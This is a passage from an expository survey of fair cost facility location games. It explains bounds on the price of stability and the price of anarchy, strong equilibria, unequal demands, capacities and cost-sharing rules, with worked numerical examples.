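In the lower-bound instance, H(√n) − H(p√n) approaches ln(1/p) as n grows, and the exact limit of the ratio is the expression above with y = 1/p. The best p is 1/3.59, or about 0.28, close to the reported 0.27. The paper's two proved bounds come from the same expression, with 0.5 added to the logarithm in one and subtracted in the other.

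| y | Upper estimate (adds 0.5) | Exact logarithm | Lower estimate (subtracts 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.32 | 1.60 | 1.14 |
| 2.47 | **2.36** | 1.70 | 1.26 |
| 3.59 | 2.26 | **1.77** | 1.41 |
| 5.56 | 2.02 | 1.71 | **1.45** |
| 10 | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

The bold entries are the maxima. When y is small, most agents stay and the total cost rises little. When y is large, nearly everyone leaves, but the early leavers travel so far in the optimum that its cost is already high. The worst case lies in between, where 28% of the users remain when the last wave leaves.

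The computed values agree with this limit. They fall short of 1.7719 by 0.026 at n = 10,000, by 0.0082 at n = 100,000 and by 0.0026 at n = 1,000,000. The gap shrinks to about a third with each tenfold increase in n, as expected when the neglected terms are of order 1/√n. If the limit were wrong, the gap would have stopped shrinking.

The value 1.772 is recalculated from Hansen and Telelis's inequalities and is not a theorem of their paper, which proves a lower bound of 1.45 and an upper bound of 2.36. As a lower bound, 1.772 needs only their instance. As an upper bound, it also relies on their assumption about the order of moves, so it is only as secure as the 2.36. *On the Effectiveness of Connection Tolls in Fair Cost Facility Location Games*, by Rodrigues, Schäfer and Xavier, credits Hansen and Telelis with constant bounds for metric instances but does not state the constants. A paper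 by Rodrigues and colleagues on players with several clients does the same. Neither paper gives a smaller constant or disputes the bound.

### Agents on a line

If opening costs may differ, the price of stability on a line can be as high as in the worst metric instance that Hansen and Telelis found. In the lower-bound instance, an agent's distances to its group's facility and to the central facility add up to the distance between the two facilities, so each group fits on a line. But a line has room for only two groups, one on each side of the centre, and with so few groups the cost of the central facility is no longer negligible. Making the central facility cheap to open, as in the four-agent example, solves this problem. With one group of 100 agents, 28 of them located at the facility away from the centre, the ratio is about 1.76, and it approaches 1.772 as the number of agents grows.

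Equilibria are easier to describe on a line. Ma and colleagues show that journeys never cross in an equilibrium, meaning that an agent never uses a facility further right than one used by an agent to its right. Suppose two agents' journeys did cross, and compare what each pays now with what it would pay if it alone switched to the other's facility. The two new journeys together would be no longer than the present ones. Each agent would also pay a smaller share at its new facility than the other agent pays there now, because the facility would have one more user. The two new costs would add up to less than the two present costs, so at least one agent would gain by moving.

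The users of each facility therefore form an unbroken block along the line, so Ma and colleagues can find the outcome with the lowest potential without trying every combination. A block of k agents at facility v adds β_v · H(k) plus the agents' distances to v to the potential, however the other agents are assigned. The algorithm works from left to right and stores the lowest potential for each stretch of agents and facilities. To extend a stretch, it tries every starting point and every facility for the last block. The number of steps grows like n²m² for n agents and m facilities. With 100 agents and 10 facilities, that is about a million steps, compared with 10^100 possible outcomes.

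The equilibrium that the algorithm finds costs at most H(n) times the optimum, and no constant can replace H(n) here, even when all agents and facilities lie on a line. Suppose four agents live at one end of a road, where a facility costs 12 to open. Another facility, 6 away, costs 0.1. If all four stay, each pays 3 and nobody wants to leave. The total of 12 is optimal, so the price of stability is 1. The potential of this outcome is 12 · H(4) = 25. If all four travel, the potential is 24 + 0.1 · H(4), or about 24.2, and every mixed outcome has a potential above 28. The algorithm therefore sends all four to the distant facility at a total cost of 24.1, about twice the optimum. With n agents and a distance just under 12 · H(n)/n, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to H(n).

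This example also shows why Hansen and Telelis start from the optimum. A sequence of moves that starts there cannot end at the distant facility, because no agent wants to make the first move. The outcome with the lowest potential satisfies the H(n) bound, but no constant bound holds for it in metric instances. Ma and colleagues leave open how hard it is to compute the cheapest equilibrium, even for agents on a line.

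## What the price of anarchy adds: selfishness and failure to coordinate

The bounds so far concern the cheapest equilibrium, but agents may end up in a far more expensive one. With n agents, the most expensive equilibrium can cost n times the optimum, even when distances obey the triangle inequality.

### Why no equilibrium costs more than n times the optimum

Take any equilibrium s, and let v be the facility that agent i would use in the social optimum s*. If agent i moved to v now, it would pay at most the whole opening cost and its own journey. It has no reason to move, so its present cost cannot be higher than that:

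c_i(s) ≤ d(u_i, v) + β_v.

In the optimum, agent i pays d(u_i, v) + β_v/k, where k is the number of agents who share v there. Since k is at most n, multiplying this cost by n gives at least d(u_i, v) + β_v. So no agent pays more in s than n times its cost in the optimum, and summing over the agents gives c(s) ≤ n · c(s*).

The four-agent instance with two sites reaches this bound exactly, as does Hansen and Telelis's general version with n agents. Both have only two places, so they fit on a line, and assuming the triangle inequality cannot improve the bound.

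| Agents | Price of stability, any connection costs | Price of stability, metric instances | Price of anarchy, either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.08 | at most 2.08 | 4 |
| 100 | 5.19 | at most 2.36 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | at most 2.36 | 10,000 |

The bound is lower when the optimum spreads the agents out. If the optimum assigns at most g agents to each facility, and opening costs are a fraction θ of its total cost, the same inequalities give a price of anarchy of at most 1 + θ · (g − 1). For example, if the optimum for 10,000 agents assigns at most four to each clinic, no equilibrium costs more than four times the optimum.

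### Splitting the price of anarchy

For a single game, the price of anarchy is a product:

worst equilibrium / optimum = (best equilibrium / optimum) × (worst equilibrium / best equilibrium).

Hansen and Telelis attribute the price of stability to selfishness alone, because agents who coordinate, for instance by following outside instructions, can reach the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. They attribute the price of anarchy to both selfishness and lack of coordination. The ratio of the cost of the worst equilibrium to that of the best is therefore the part due to poor coordination.

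| Game | Optimum | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Best / optimum | Worst / best | Worst / optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents at u, two sites | 12 | 12 | 48 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Two agents, shared facility at 11, private ones at 10 and 5 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Both games side by side | 23 | 27 | 63 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 2.74 |

In the last row, six agents play the two games in regions too far apart to affect each other. A planner who could give orders would spend 23. If everyone followed an adviser who could recommend only stable outcomes, the cost would be 27. Without a planner or an adviser, the agents might pay 63.

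One can test these labels by imagining unselfish agents, who each try to lower the total cost. Such agents would never leave the optimum, since no move from it can lower the total, so the loss in the two-agent game would disappear. But unselfish agents who all started at v in the four-agent game would stay there unless they agreed to move together, because the first one to return to u would raise the total from 48 to 51.

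Even when the price of stability is high, a small reduction in selfishness may be enough to make an optimum stable. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure this separately, as the smallest fraction of the total welfare that one must offer each player to make an optimum stable. In a game with costs, each agent would bear a fraction α of the social cost on top of its own. In the two-agent game, agent 2's cost is then 5.5 + 11α if it shares and 5 + 16α if it leaves, so it stays once α reaches 0.1. In the game with four successive defections, α = 0.01 is enough, although the price of stability is 2.06, compared with 1.36 in the two-agent game. Apt and Schäfer describe their measure as unrelated to both the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

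The product rule holds for each game, but not for the worst values over a class of games. For four agents, the worst price of stability is 2.08 and the worst ratio between two equilibria is 4, but the price of anarchy is 4, not their product of 8.3. This is because different games produce the two extremes. When four agents leave a shared facility one by one, only one equilibrium exists, so the ratio between equilibria is 1. When all four agents live at u, the optimum is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Dividing the class values is also unreliable, since 4/2.08 is about 1.9, which understates how much poor coordination can add in the game with two sites.

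### How far apart equilibria can be

*Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs* (Dürr and Nguyen, 2007) called the ratio of worst to best equilibrium the social cost discrepancy. Dürr and Nguyen thought it could be unfair to compare an equilibrium with an optimum that selfish agents may never reach. A small discrepancy means it matters little which equilibrium the agents reach. They also interpreted the ratio as a measure of how much choice a game offers.

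In their game, n agents each open one facility in a network of m places, with one customer at each place. Each customer goes to the nearest facility, or splits evenly among facilities that are equally near. Each agent wants as many customers as possible, while the social cost is the total distance that customers travel. There are no opening costs.

The gap can be large even in a very regular network. Suppose ten hubs lie on a ring road, 20 steps apart, and 100 customers live on side roads one step from each hub. One customer also lives at each of the 200 places on the ring, which makes 1,200 customers. If the ten agents choose the hubs, each serves 120 customers and the total distance is 2,000. If they choose the ten midpoints between hubs, each still serves 120, but the total distance is 12,000. Both outcomes are equilibria. An agent that moves from a midpoint towards a hub wins all of that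 hub's side-road customers but loses its half of those at the hub on its other side, so it gains nothing. The hubs are also the optimal sites, so the price of stability is 1 and the whole sixfold loss comes from poor coordination.

With hubs ten times as far apart and 100 times as many side roads, the ratio rises to 51. It grows like the square root of the number of customers per agent, √(m/n), and Dürr and Nguyen prove that the worst case grows at least this fast. Their upper bound is of order √(mn). The two bounds grow at the same rate for a fixed number of agents, but Dürr and Nguyen left the gap open for the general case.

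The upper bound holds because the facilities in one equilibrium cannot be very far from those in another. In an equilibrium, no agent has more than twice as many customers as another, since the agent with fewer could move to the same place and take at least half of the other's customers. Every agent therefore has more than half the average. Now suppose that a second equilibrium has no facility near some agent and its neighbours in the first. The agent with the fewest customers in the second equilibrium could move into the middle of the gap and win all the customers that at least two agents had in the first. That is more than the average, so it would want to move, and the second would not be an equilibrium.

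### Which measure suits which situation

The price of stability suits settings where someone can make a proposal. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that users of a network usually interact through a protocol, which in effect proposes a solution to everyone. Since each user can accept it or defect, the best that a protocol can propose is the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. Roughgarden (2013), in *Best-Case and Strong Nash Equilibria*, gives everyday examples, such as the side of the road on which a country drives and the default settings of software. Users keep a default if no other setting serves them better, so a designer can choose the best default that they would keep.

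The price of anarchy suits settings with, in Anshelevich and colleagues' words, "essentially no protocol", because it gives a guarantee for every equilibrium, however the agents reach it. Roughgarden and Tardos argue that when it is close to 1, selfish behaviour is benign and even complete control over the agents would bring little benefit. A price of stability close to 1 does not justify that conclusion, because it guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists.

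In facility location, though, the guarantee is too weak to be much use. A price of anarchy of n comes from equilibria that look implausible, such as four agents travelling to a distant site when each could have the same service at home. Roughgarden compares the network version to the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, in which consumers could all end up with the worse technology because nobody wanted to switch alone. He calls the bad equilibrium "manifestly unreasonable" and complains that it hides everything else about the game. He finds the game with successive defections more compelling because no equilibrium avoids the loss, although that loss is only H(n).

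Researchers agree less about what the price of anarchy measures. In *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati interpret it as the lack of coordination between selfish agents. This interpretation fits the game with two sites but not the two-agent game, where the price of anarchy is 1.36 and perfect coordination on an equilibrium would not reduce it.

### Free choices, central advice

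Many authors describe the price of stability as the cost of decentralisation. *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (2018) defines it as society's loss from having no central authority, assuming that players will collaborate in a suggested equilibrium. *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (2026), a study of competing facilities, defines it more carefully as the increase in cost when the solution must be an equilibrium but one may choose which.

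The assumption leaves a good deal of centralisation in place. Somebody has to know every agent's location and costs, work out the best equilibrium and tell all the agents, who must then expect one another to follow the advice. In the six-agent example, replacing the planner with such an adviser raises the cost from 23 to 27. Removing the adviser as well could add another 36. The price of stability measures only the loss from giving up the power to compel, so it is a lower limit on the loss from full decentralisation.

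The price of stability also depends on how the costs are divided. In the two-agent game, suppose agent 1 paid 6.50 of the shared facility's cost of 11 and agent 2 paid 4.50. Neither would leave, since their private facilities cost 10 and 5. The price of stability would fall from 1.36 to 1, although the agents would be just as free to choose their facilities as before. The price of anarchy would stay at 1.36, because if both agents were using private facilities, neither would switch to the shared one and pay for it alone.

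Some researchers therefore study how to design the rule. Harks and von Falkenhausen (2014), in *Optimal cost sharing for capacitated facility location games*, look for sharing rules that minimise the two prices. Roughgarden and Tardos report a result by Chen and co-authors that, in network design, equal division has the lowest worst-case price of stability among rules that ignore the structure of the network, but rules that use that structure can do better. So H(n) is partly due to equal division, and a different rule could lower it.

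A game without an equilibrium has no price of stability. Equal agents who split opening costs equally always have an equilibrium, but Dürr and Nguyen give a network with nine customers on which two competing agents have none. Wherever one agent stands, the other can move to a place that wins at least 5 customers, so in an equilibrium both would need at least 5, and there are only 9. Neither the price of anarchy nor the price of stability measures the losses in such a game, where the agents may keep moving for ever.

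### When groups can move together

Agents may be able to make agreements in small groups, which is an intermediate case between following an adviser and acting entirely alone. A strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, is an outcome from which no group of agents can move together so that every member gains. Every strong equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium, because a group can consist of one agent.

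*Strong price of anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) compares the cost of strong equilibria with the optimal cost. The strong price of anarchy uses the most expensive strong equilibrium, and the strong price of stability uses the cheapest. When strong equilibria exist, both ratios lie between the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

In the game with two sites, any two agents at v could return to u together and pay 6 each instead of 12. The expensive equilibrium is therefore not strong, and the strong price of anarchy is 1. In the two-agent game, agent 2 would not return to the shared facility because its cost would rise from 5 to 5.50. The only equilibrium is therefore strong, and the ratio remains 1.36. In these games, allowing groups to move removes the loss from poor coordination but leaves the loss from selfishness.

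Andelman and colleagues use the gap between the price of anarchy and the strong price of anarchy in the same way. In one of their games, agents choose machines for their jobs. Each agent's cost is the load on its machine, and the social cost is the highest load. If a job can take longer on one machine than on another, the price of anarchy has no limit. The strong price of anarchy is at most 2m − 1 with m machines, so coordination would prevent most of the worst-case loss.

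However, a strong equilibrium may not exist. Hansen and Telelis show this with three agents on a ring of six places. In a version with whole numbers, a facility costs 18 to open anywhere, and neighbouring agents live 12 apart. Each pair of neighbours has one more place between them, at a distance of 7 clockwise from one agent and 5 anticlockwise from the next. Two neighbours who meet there split the opening cost and pay 7 + 9 = 16 and 5 + 9 = 14, while the third agent opens a facility at home for 18.

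| Who shares a facility | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays | Who would gain by moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 3 and 1, to pay 16 and 14 |
| 3 and 1 | 14 | 18 | 16 | 2 and 3, to pay 16 and 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 1 and 2, to pay 16 and 14 |

The agent alone at home can always find a partner who has a cost of 16 and would prefer 14, so the pairs keep changing. If all three agents stay at home, any two of them would gain by meeting. In the remaining equilibrium, all three meet at one agent's home, where the host has a cost of 6 and each visitor 18. The total of 42 is also the social optimum, so the price of stability is 1. But the two visitors would rather meet each other, with costs of 16 and 14, which would lower their combined cost by 6 and raise the host's by 12.

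### Almost strong equilibria

Hansen and Telelis avoid the problem by ignoring small gains. An outcome is an α-approximate strong equilibrium if no group can move and cut every member's cost by a factor of more than α. They prove that one always exists for α = e ≈ 2.718, for any connection costs and even when agents' demands differ.

For equal agents, the proof uses the product of all n agents' costs. Suppose that from every outcome some group could move and cut each member's cost by a factor of more than e. There are finitely many outcomes, so a long enough sequence of these moves would have to return to an earlier one. When q agents move, their savings divide the product by more than e^q, but the costs of the agents who stay may rise. At a facility where a agents stay and b leave, each remaining share of the opening cost grows by a factor of at most (a + b)/a, and connection costs do not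 change. These increases multiply the product by at most (1 + b/a)^a, which is less than e^b. Over all facilities, this comes to at most e^q. The product therefore falls with every move, so the sequence can never return to an earlier outcome. This contradicts the assumption, so there must be an outcome from which no group can make such a move.

The value e is a worst-case guarantee, and a much smaller factor is enough for many games. On the ring, the outcome with all three agents at one home is 1.125-approximate, since one of the two visitors can cut its cost only from 18 to 16. An earlier version of Hansen and Telelis's paper also claimed the result for 2.36, but they withdrew it as erroneous.

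### What strong equilibria cost

Every strong equilibrium costs at most H(n) times the optimum. Suppose g agents use facility v in the optimum, and let x_i be agent i's distance to v. In a strong equilibrium, these agents cannot all gain by moving to v together, so at least one of them already pays at most x_i + β_v/g. The other g − 1 cannot all gain by moving to v either, so one of them pays at most x_i + β_v/(g − 1). The same argument applies to each smaller group, down to the last agent, who pays at most x_i + β_v. The g agents therefore pay at most the sum of their distances to v plus β_v · H(g). Summed over all facilities, this bound equals Φ(s*), the potential of the optimum, which is at most H(n) · c(s*).

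Roughgarden gives the corresponding proof for networks. He notes that neither this guarantee nor the H(n) bound on the price of stability implies the other, because this guarantee covers every strong equilibrium but a game may have no strong equilibrium. No smaller bound holds in general, because the costly equilibrium in the game with successive defections is strong. For e-approximate strong equilibria, which always exist, Hansen and Telelis's bound is e times larger, which is still of order ln n.

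For metric instances, they prove a constant bound but do not state its value. Their final formula gives about 31 for e-approximate strong equilibria, which is smaller than e · H(n) only when there are more than roughly 50,000 agents.

For exact strong equilibria, a much better constant follows from the inequalities already used. Number the agents of a group so that agent k is the one that pays at most x_k + β_v/k. Call the amount by which an agent's cost exceeds its distance to v its burden, and write the largest burden in the group as β_v/r. The agent with this burden could have followed agent k to its facility, and the triangle inequality then gives

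x_k ≥ ½ · (β_v/r − β_v/k).

The burdens add up to at most β_v · (1 + H(g) − H(r)). The same two estimates gave the maximum of 1.772 for the price of stability, so in a metric instance no strong equilibrium costs more than 1.772 times the optimum. Non-integer values of r do not raise the maximum. If the largest burden is below β_v/g, the group pays no more than in the optimum.

This argument does not follow a sequence of moves, so it does not need Hansen and Telelis's assumption about the order in which agents leave. It therefore also gives stronger support for the upper bound of 1.772 on the price of stability in metric instances that have a strong equilibrium.

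The limit cannot be lower, as the road with a hub and a village shows. Everyone ends up at the hub, and no group will return to the village. If all four agents returned, the one at kilometre 7.5 would pay 7.51 instead of 7.50. Without that agent, the one at kilometre 8 would pay 8.01 instead of 8.00, and the other two would refuse for the same reason. The equilibrium is therefore strong. It costs 1.55 times the optimum, and with more agents the ratio approaches 1.772.

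## Counterexamples: unequal agents, limited capacity and other ways to share costs

The bounds so far assume that all agents have equal weight, that each needs one facility, that a facility can serve every agent, and that its users split the opening cost equally. If one of these assumptions changes, the price of stability can rise sharply, and some games have no equilibrium. Most of the evidence consists of single worst-case instances.

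### Agents with different demands

A company with more customers stores and sends more data. Hansen and Telelis therefore give each agent i a demand w_i and divide the opening cost in proportion to demand. If W_v is the total demand of the agents at facility v, agent i pays

c_i(s) = w_i · d(u_i, v) + β_v · w_i / W_v.

Unequal demands can raise the price of stability when agents share costs in proportion to demand. Suppose two agents with demands 1 and 9 can share a facility that costs 10, paying 1 and 9 respectively. The light agent could instead use a private facility that costs 9.9, and the heavy agent one that costs 8.9. The heavy agent leaves the shared facility to save 0.1, and the light agent, who would now have to pay 10, leaves too. The only equilibrium costs 18.8, or 1.88 times the optimum, whereas the ratio for two equal agents can't exceed 1.5.

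The game with successive defections extends in the same way. Let W_i be the total demand of agents 1 to i, and let agent i have a private facility that costs w_i/W_i. The shared facility costs slightly more than 1. The highest-numbered agent using it always pays more than its private facility costs, so the only equilibrium has everyone in private facilities. If the demands are 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every private facility after the first costs 1/2. With ten agents, the equilibrium costs about 5.5 times the optimum, while H(10) is only 2.93. For demands of this form, the ratio is close to 1 + 0.72 · ln W, where W is the total demand.

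Hansen and Telelis prove an upper bound of the same order. If the smallest demand is 1, the argument that gave H(n) for strong equilibria now gives 1 + ln W, or e times as much for e-approximate strong equilibria. They list finding good lower bounds for unequal demands as an open problem. The example with doubling demands gives such a bound for non-metric instances, but it doesn't settle whether a constant bound still holds when distances obey the triangle inequality.

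It is also unclear whether an exact equilibrium always exists when demands differ. The potential function works for equal agents because the shares they pay on arrival add up to the same total in any order. With demands 1 and 2 and an opening cost of 1, the total is 1 + 2/3 if the light agent arrives first and 1 + 1/3 if the heavy one does. For two agents, multiplying each payment by the agent's demand makes the total the same in either order (7/3 in this example), so an equilibrium always exists. This method fails for demands 1, 1 and 2, where the total is 2.5 if the heavy agent arrives last and 2.58 if it arrives second.

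*On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* gives a more general result for two agents. Continuous cost functions guarantee an equilibrium in every two-player game if and only if they are monotonic and any two non-constant functions differ only by a scaling and a shift. The opening cost per unit of demand, β_v/W_v, meets this condition for positive demands because the costs of two facilities differ only by a scaling.

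Chen and Roughgarden found network design games with three or more agents and unequal demands that have no equilibrium. In 2008, Hansen and Telelis asked whether facility location games with unequal demands can also lack an equilibrium. The question was still open in 2019, when Rodrigues and colleagues answered it for agents who need more than one facility.

### Agents with several terminals

Rodrigues and colleagues let one agent control several terminals, much as a supermarket chain has many stores that each need a warehouse. The terminals that use a facility split its opening cost equally, so an agent with two of the three terminals pays two thirds. An agent with a demand of 3 then behaves like an agent with three terminals in one place. Rodrigues and colleagues used this to turn an example with unequal demands into one with equal terminals.

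One counterexample has three agents and no equilibrium. In a version with whole numbers, agent A has eight terminals, B has two and C has four.

| Facility | Opening cost | Terminals that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 140 | half of each agent's terminals |
| North | 150 | the other half of A's, and B's other terminal |
| South | 170 | the other half of C's, and B's other terminal |
| A's own | 231 | all of A's |
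| C's own | 208 | all of C's |

B always has one terminal at the hub and must choose north or south for the other. Choosing north adds 24 to its connection cost. A and C each choose between their own facility and a pair of facilities that they might share. Suppose B starts at south, and A and C start at their own facilities.

| Agent that moves | From | To | It paid | It pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
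| C | its own | south and hub | 208 | 206.67 |
| A | its own | north and hub | 231 | 230 |
| B | south | north | 76.67 | 74 |
| C | south and hub | its own | 210 | 208 |
| A | north and hub | its own | 232 | 231 |
| B | north | south | 314 | 310 |

The last move restores the starting position. No other outcome is stable either. When B is at south, C prefers to share with it, C's presence at the hub leads A to join it there, and B then leaves because A is at north. When B is at north, C goes home, A follows because the hub has become too expensive, and B pays for north alone.

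Requiring connection costs to satisfy the triangle inequality does not rule out this counterexample. If every permitted connection costs a further 240 per terminal, and every other connection costs as much as the shortest detour, which is at least 720, then the instance is metric. No agent takes a detour, because the extra distance costs more than the agent could save on opening costs.

#### How the unstable part removes the good equilibrium

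Adding one more terminal at south stops the cycle. C then always has someone to share with, so it stays at south and the hub, A stays at north and the hub, and B settles at south, where its share falls to 42.5. Rodrigues and colleagues use this to build a game in which the three agents keep cycling under the planner's solution.

The n agents can share a central facility that costs 1, and each can reach it at almost no cost. Every agent also has an alternative that costs about 1 by itself, mostly for travel. Agent 1's alternative is the south facility in the unstable part, where all costs are scaled down until they are negligible. Three of the other agents can double as A, B and C, because their two roles do not affect each other.

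In the optimum everyone uses the central facility, at a total cost of about 1. But then agent 1 is not at south, and A, B and C never reach a stable arrangement. A smaller group cannot use the central facility in an equilibrium either, because agent 1 could join it and pay at most about 1/2 instead of 1. So in any equilibrium the central facility is closed, all n agents pay about 1 each, and the price of stability is close to n.

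No equilibrium can be much worse, because the price of anarchy is at most n even when agents have several terminals. With such agents, the price of stability and the price of anarchy are therefore both of order n, even in metric instances, where the price of stability is constant if each agent has one terminal.

The result depends on agents moving for very small savings. In the whole-number version, A moves to save 1 out of 231 or 232. If A ignored savings below half a percent, the three agents could settle with A at north and the hub, B at north and C at home. Everyone could then use the central facility, and this near-equilibrium would cost about the same as the optimum, whereas the cheapest exact equilibrium costs about n times the optimum.

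#### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-hard, even for metric instances with six agents. Rodrigues and colleagues prove this by translating logical formulas into games. Each formula is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions of the form "x is true" or "x is false", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one condition in every clause true.

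For each variable, one agent chooses between a "true" facility and a "false" one. Each clause has a copy of the unstable trio, with a pair of extra terminals for each of its three conditions. If the variable's agent picks the facility that matches a condition, the first terminal of the pair joins it there. The second terminal then has no one to share a nearby facility with, so it connects to the trio's south facility, which stops the cycle. If the condition fails, the two terminals share the nearby facility and do not stabilize the trio. The game has an equilibrium exactly when the variable agents can choose facilities so that at least one condition holds in every clause. Even checking a proposed equilibrium is hard, because an agent with many terminals must solve a facility location problem to find its best response.

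### Facilities with limited capacity

Suppose each agent has one terminal again, but each facility can hold only a limited number of agents. Anyone at an overfull facility incurs a prohibitive penalty. The constant bound for metric instances then fails, because its proof assumes that an agent who stays behind could have followed one who left, which is impossible if the new facility is full.

The effect occurs in the game with successive defections even when all four agents are in the same place. The shared facility costs 1.01 and has room for everyone. Four smaller facilities cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and hold one agent each. If k agents use the shared facility, k of the small ones are vacant, and the cheapest of these costs at most 1/k. Each agent at the shared facility pays 1.01/k, so any of them would gain by leaving. In every equilibrium, the agents therefore fill the four small facilities,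 at a total cost of 25/12, which is 2.06 times the optimum. All distances are zero, so the game is metric. With n agents, the ratio approaches H(n) as the shared facility's cost approaches 1.

The potential function still gives H(n) as an upper bound on the price of stability. If agents start from the optimum and make improving moves, none of them enters a full facility, so each move lowers the potential as before. Rodrigues and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Rodrigues and Xavier for the result that the price of stability is of order ln n in metric games with capacities.

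When facilities have limited capacity, the price of anarchy is unbounded. Suppose two agents live a distance L apart, each next to a facility that costs 1 and holds one agent. If each uses the other's facility, neither can switch to the nearer one because it is full. The total cost is 2 + 2L, while the optimum is 2. This loss comes entirely from poor coordination, since both agents would gain by swapping facilities.

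Capacities can also make the price of stability unbounded when agents have several terminals each. Rodrigues and colleagues show this with a non-metric instance that gives each agent in the unstable trio one extra terminal. The trio is stable only if A's extra terminal uses south, which requires B's extra terminal not to use a cheap facility where A's could join it for 1/4. B's extra terminal therefore fills another cheap facility, which has room for only one terminal, and C's extra terminal has to open a facility that costs U. The optimum avoids this cost, and U can be arbitrarily large.

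### Using a facility that someone else has paid for

In the selfish caching game, which Chun and co-authors introduced in 2004, each agent either opens a facility at its own location and pays the full opening cost, or uses another agent's facility and pays only the connection cost. The opening cost is the same at every location. Hansen and Telelis report that both the price of stability and the price of anarchy are unbounded in this game.

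Suppose two villages of ten agents each are 11 apart, and opening a facility costs 12. The optimum opens one facility in each village, for a total cost of 24. But either owner could save 1 by closing its facility and travelling to the other, so the optimum is not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, only one village has a facility and the ten agents in the other village travel to it, for a total cost of 12 + 110 = 122. The price of stability is about 5.1, and it grows in proportion to the size of the villages. Splitting each facility's cost equally among its users would avoid this loss, since each agent would pay 1.20 and nobody would travel.

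An equilibrium always exists, because one can open facilities one by one wherever the nearest existing one is at least 12 away. But an owner bears the whole cost of its facility and ignores the benefit to its neighbours. In the two villages, a payment of 1 would be enough for an owner to keep its facility open, and each of its nine neighbours would lose 11 if it closed. Chun and co-authors extended the game to let agents pay each other, which makes the optimum an equilibrium and lowers the price of stability to 1.

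### Contributions that agents choose themselves

In *Non-cooperative Facility Location and Covering Games*, Cardinal and Hoefer let agents decide how much to offer towards each facility and connection. A facility opens if the offers cover its cost, and then everyone may use it, including agents who offered nothing.

If each agent has one terminal, the price of stability is 1, although the price of anarchy is still n. Each user of a facility that is open in the optimum would contribute at most the cost of its best alternative minus its current connection cost. If these amounts added up to less than the opening cost, the planner could lower the total cost by closing the facility and sending its users to their alternatives, which is impossible in an optimum. The users can therefore cover the opening cost without giving anyone a reason to leave.

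When agents have several terminals, there may be no stable outcome. For example, suppose sites X and Y cost 10 each to open and site Z costs 15. Agent 1 has one terminal, which can use X or Y. Agent 2 has two terminals, one that can use X or Z and another that can use Y or Z. Each of these connections costs 10, and all other connections cost at least 30.

If X and Y are both open, agent 1 can drop any contribution to one and use the other, so in an equilibrium it would pay for neither. Agent 2 would then have to pay 20 when it could open Z for 15. If Z and X are open, agent 1 must be paying for X, because agent 2 can serve both of its terminals from Z. But agent 2 could then use X for free and replace Z with Y, which costs 10. The same argument rules out Z and Y, so the game has no equilibrium.

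Cardinal and Hoefer attach such a pair of agents to a larger game, and the only stable outcomes are again expensive. For metric instances, they show that the price of stability can be at least n − 2, while the price of anarchy is exactly n. They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists. Approximate stability is much easier to achieve. They give a fast algorithm for metric instances that finds an outcome costing at most three times the optimum, in which no agent can cut its own cost by more than a factor of 3. Even when agents have many terminals, a game has an optimal exact equilibrium if a planner could not lower the optimal cost by opening fractions of facilities.

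Hoefer's *Competitive Cost Sharing with Economies of Scale* relaxes the extreme assumption of free use. A facility that serves k agents costs g(k) times its basic price, where g(1) = 1 and each additional user adds no more than the one before. A group can use a facility only if it has paid the price for its size. The price of anarchy is exactly n/g(n), and the price of stability can be of the same order. For example, if g(k) is the square root of k, the price of anarchy for 100 agents is 10. If g(k) = k, each user adds the full basic price and every equilibrium is optimal. For any other g, some games have no equilibrium.

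### Rules designed to limit the loss

An unequal split can make the optimum stable, as the two-agent game with a shared facility costing 11 showed. Harks and von Falkenhausen give a rule for choosing such splits, even when demands are unequal. Users of a facility pay in proportion to the most they would contribute before leaving, and an agent who switches to a facility pays its whole cost. In the two-agent game, agent 1 pays 7.33 and agent 2 pays 3.67. Under this rule, the price of stability is always 1 when facilities have fixed opening costs, or any costs that rise more and more slowly with use.

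Under this rule, an agent with poor alternatives pays more than its neighbour for the same service, which many people would call unfair. The designer must also know every agent's alternatives and the optimal solution. Finding that solution is NP-hard, and Harks and von Falkenhausen show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find cost shares close to the best ones.

Capacities limit what any cost-sharing rule can achieve. In the game with four agents in one place, the shares of the k users of the shared facility must add up to 1.01, so at least one of them pays 1.01/k or more, however the cost is divided. That agent leaves, because a small facility that costs at most 1/k is vacant and a lone user pays only its cost. Every rule therefore leads to the same loss. Harks and von Falkenhausen prove that H(n) is the lowest price of stability a rule can guarantee when costs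 may rise in any way with use, which includes capacities.

This rule prevents bad equilibria better than equal split does. When two agents occupy each other's facilities and both facilities are full, the rule charges the cost of overcrowding to the agent who does not belong there. Each agent can therefore return to its own facility at no cost, which forces the other out. The price of anarchy is n, whereas under equal split it is unbounded. No rule can guarantee less than n, because n agents who each use a private facility costing 1 gain nothing by moving alone to a shared facility that also costs 1.

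### Agents who want to be together

Internet service providers join exchange points to pass traffic directly to each other. Anshelevich and Zhu (2020), in *Forming better stable solutions in Group Formation Games*, model this as a facility game in which each agent may join at most one facility. The cost of joining depends on the agent and the facility. Any two agents who do not share a facility each pay a separation cost. Each facility also has a fixed opening cost, which a coordinator may divide among its users in any way.

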